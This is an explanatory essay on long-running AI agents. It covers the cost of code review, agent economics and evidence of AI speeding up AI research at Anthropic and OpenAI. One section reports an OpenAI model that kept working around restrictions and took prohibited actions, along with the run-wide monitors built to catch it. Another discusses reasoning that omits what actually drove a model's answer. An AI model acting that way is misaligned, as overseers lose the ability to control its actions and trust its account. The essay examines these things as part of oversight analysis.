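Here f is the share of the original time spent on that part, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose the shared-lists feature takes one person eight hours to write and a second person two hours to review, so f is 0.8. If an agent makes the writing 16 times faster, the job takes 2.5 hours instead of 10, a fourfold speed-up. Even instant writing would give only a fivefold speed-up, because the review still takes two hours. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can get through 20 such features, however many the agents write.

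The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company estimates that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the October data.

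Teams can respond by reviewing less, as the company that doubled its pull requests did. That removes the queue, but also part of the evidence that the code is good. Where automated tests cover what matters, they are a better way to save reviewers' time, since reviewers can then concentrate on the design and on what the tests leave out.

### When an agent keeps trying

Persistence helps an agent get through a long job, but it can also lead the agent to violate its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way to finish. During limited internal use, it sometimes took actions that its instructions or restrictions prohibited, and OpenAI paused access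 to it.

Approving actions one at a time protects only weakly against this, because each action can look reasonable alone. In the to-do app, an agent might copy a login function into a new file, improve the copy, make the rest of the app use it and delete the original as unused. A user who approved those four edits separately could miss that the agent had replaced the login code.

OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this in long runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed, and because it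 used the observed failures to design the safeguards, they may work less well on new kinds of failure.

Large numbers of agents make such monitors unavoidable. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. A monitor checks every action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of the most serious.

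Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. It must therefore process 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and pass only one in every one or two million on to people. These figures don't measure how many violations both monitors miss. Anthropic could estimate that by having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, or by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch.

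### What written thinking tells a reviewer

Written thinking can show a reviewer why an agent chose a design, what it rejected and whether it noticed a conflict in its instructions. It can also expose a bad plan before the agent acts on it. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model stated both in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was working around a restriction, so anyone reading along could have stopped it.

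But the thinking isn't a complete record of what the model computed. Researchers call thinking faithful if it includes the considerations that led to the answer. Suppose a project file contains the expected output of a test. If the agent writes different code when someone removes the file, but never mentions the file in its thinking, the thinking isn't faithful. Someone reviewing a single run can't make that comparison, because they don't have a second run without the file.

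There are two reasons to expect such omissions. First, a model can answer a short question without writing anything down but has to write out the steps of a longer calculation, so its thinking is most useful to reviewers on problems that need many dependent steps. Second, reinforcement learning on final answers rewards any thinking that precedes a right answer, whether or not it truthfully describes how the model got there.

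Length is a problem too. A model could write 5.4 million tokens in a 30-hour run, or about four million words, assuming three words for every four tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 270 hours to read them. In practice, another model has to do most of the reading. Customers of Anthropic's current models see at most a summary anyway.

A suspicious passage in a model's thinking is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so reading the thinking may not work as well on future models.

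### Are long runs cheaper than people?

The price of one successful run understates the cost of using an agent, because someone also has to pay for the failures and the review. Let a be the average cost of an attempt, r the cost of reviewing it, p the chance that the work is acceptable, and H the cost of having a person do the job. If a person takes over whenever the agent fails, the expected cost is:

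a + r + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H only if a + r < p × H. The same condition applies if the agent retries until it succeeds, provided each attempt has the same independent chance of success.

Suppose a six-hour job costs $600 when a person does it. A successful agent run costs $20 and a failed one $40, since failed runs tend to use up to twice as many tokens. Reviewers cost $100 an hour and always recognise a failure. The table shows how long reviewers can spend checking each attempt before the agent stops saving money.

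| Chance of acceptable work | Average cost of an attempt | Longest review that still saves money |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $36 | 50 minutes |
| 35% | $33 | 1 h 46 min |
| 50% | $30 | 2 h 42 min |
| 80% | $24 | 4 h 34 min |

In October, OpenAI estimated a 35% success rate for its own tasks of four to eight hours. At that rate, free tokens would extend the permissible review time by only 20 minutes, while raising the success rate to 50% would extend it by nearly an hour. For jobs like this one, reliability and ease of review matter more than token prices. The calculation still overstates the agent's value, because it leaves out faults that reviewers miss and someone has to fix later.

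Long jobs can cost much more per success. Suppose an attempt costs $5 for each hour the job would take a person, and the agent's half-life is five hours. A five-hour job costs $25 per attempt and succeeds half the time under Ord's constant-failure formula, so each success costs $50 on average. A 30-hour job costs $150 per attempt and succeeds once in 64 attempts, so each success costs $9,600. The flatter logistic curve gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 20% chance on a 30-hour task, which would lower the cost to $750.

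If the 30-hour job splits into six parts that can each pass a reliable check before the next begins, the expected cost falls to $300 plus the cost of the checks. Compilers and ports suit agents so well largely because they can be split this way. The estimate also assumes that retries are independent, but in METR's data, agents fail some tasks every time, so retrying those tasks adds cost without finishing them.

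The Bun port looks cheap by this standard. Sumner thought the job would take roughly 6,000 hours by hand, and the tokens cost $165,000, so the agents were cheaper if an engineer's hour costs more than $27.50. Including Sumner's own time and the later fixes would raise that figure, but probably not enough to change the result. The saving is partly hypothetical, since his team wouldn't have done the port by hand.

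The Next Web reports that agents used 800 hours and about $18,000 on a research project at Anthropic, compared with a week's work by two researchers. If the researchers worked 80 hours in total, the agents were cheaper only if an hour of a researcher's time costs more than $225. This compares only the cost, not the quality of the research.

Heavy users can spend as much on agents as on salaries. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation by agent usage was using more than $600 of computation a day at list prices, and someone at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but an outside company would not get that discount.

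So far, companies seem to use agents more to produce extra work than to cut costs. Anthropic interviewed 58 customers for a study it published in November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, more customers reported gains in output or service than savings, and employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two firms. About two-thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI, while ten said they had hired more. The interviews cover AI use in general and include only Anthropic's customers, but they suggest that when AI replaces labour, hiring is affected first.

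### Do long runs foreshadow automated AI research?

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent could meet it while failing at most such tasks.

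In the six months before the announcement, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. If that share also held in October, when 35% of such tasks succeeded, agents completed fewer than 18% of them without help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, so agents might have been able to complete more of these tasks alone.

OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent stuck in a loop for eight hours presumably adds as much to the total as one that solves a problem in that time. Researchers are running more experiments, but OpenAI's computing capacity has grown too. High-level planning remains a tiny part of what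 the agents do.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely by itself). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August 2026, Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

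The 26% figure measures a share of the work, not speed. If that share took no time and everything else stayed the same, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks.

Choosing what to try next may be harder to automate than coding. Anthropic tested Claude on this at 129 points in past research projects, and The Decoder reports that Claude proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of them. However, Anthropic had picked points where the researcher went on to take a detour, and those decisions are much easier to improve on than a researcher's typical ones.

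#### How much faster is Anthropic?

The best evidence on actual acceleration comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

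METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The pace rose to about 1.9 times the old rate, so on that estimate AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7 times.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) mentions two further doubts: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both a doubling and a much smaller gain are plausible on this evidence.

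Staff estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and making one person faster at some tasks doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

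Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions an earlier self-reported figure. It gives a low-confidence estimate that AI at the time helped about as much as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reaches a higher estimate from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents pad Anthropic's code with as many redundant lines as they did in the SlopCodeBench comparison, the increase would shrink from eightfold to about 5.5-fold.

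#### From assistance to a feedback loop

METR's result supports the view that AI can speed up AI research, but is weaker evidence that long unattended runs can do the research. Staff told METR that they made progress mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. In a reply quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

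However, AI research can speed itself up even while people are still involved, as long as research speed grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster. If the next improvement of the same size needs 10% more work, it takes 1.1/1.2, or 92%, of the time the last one took, and progress keeps accelerating. If it needs 30% more work, it takes 108% of the time, and progress slows even though the models are helping more than ever.

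METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi treats the report as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors without people) could be less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown.

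But one year of faster progress at one company is equally consistent with a single jump in pace and a loop that keeps accelerating. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

Better data would help, but benchmarks alone can't supply it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies also track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work and whether oversight keeps pace. Outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Even in METR's assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.
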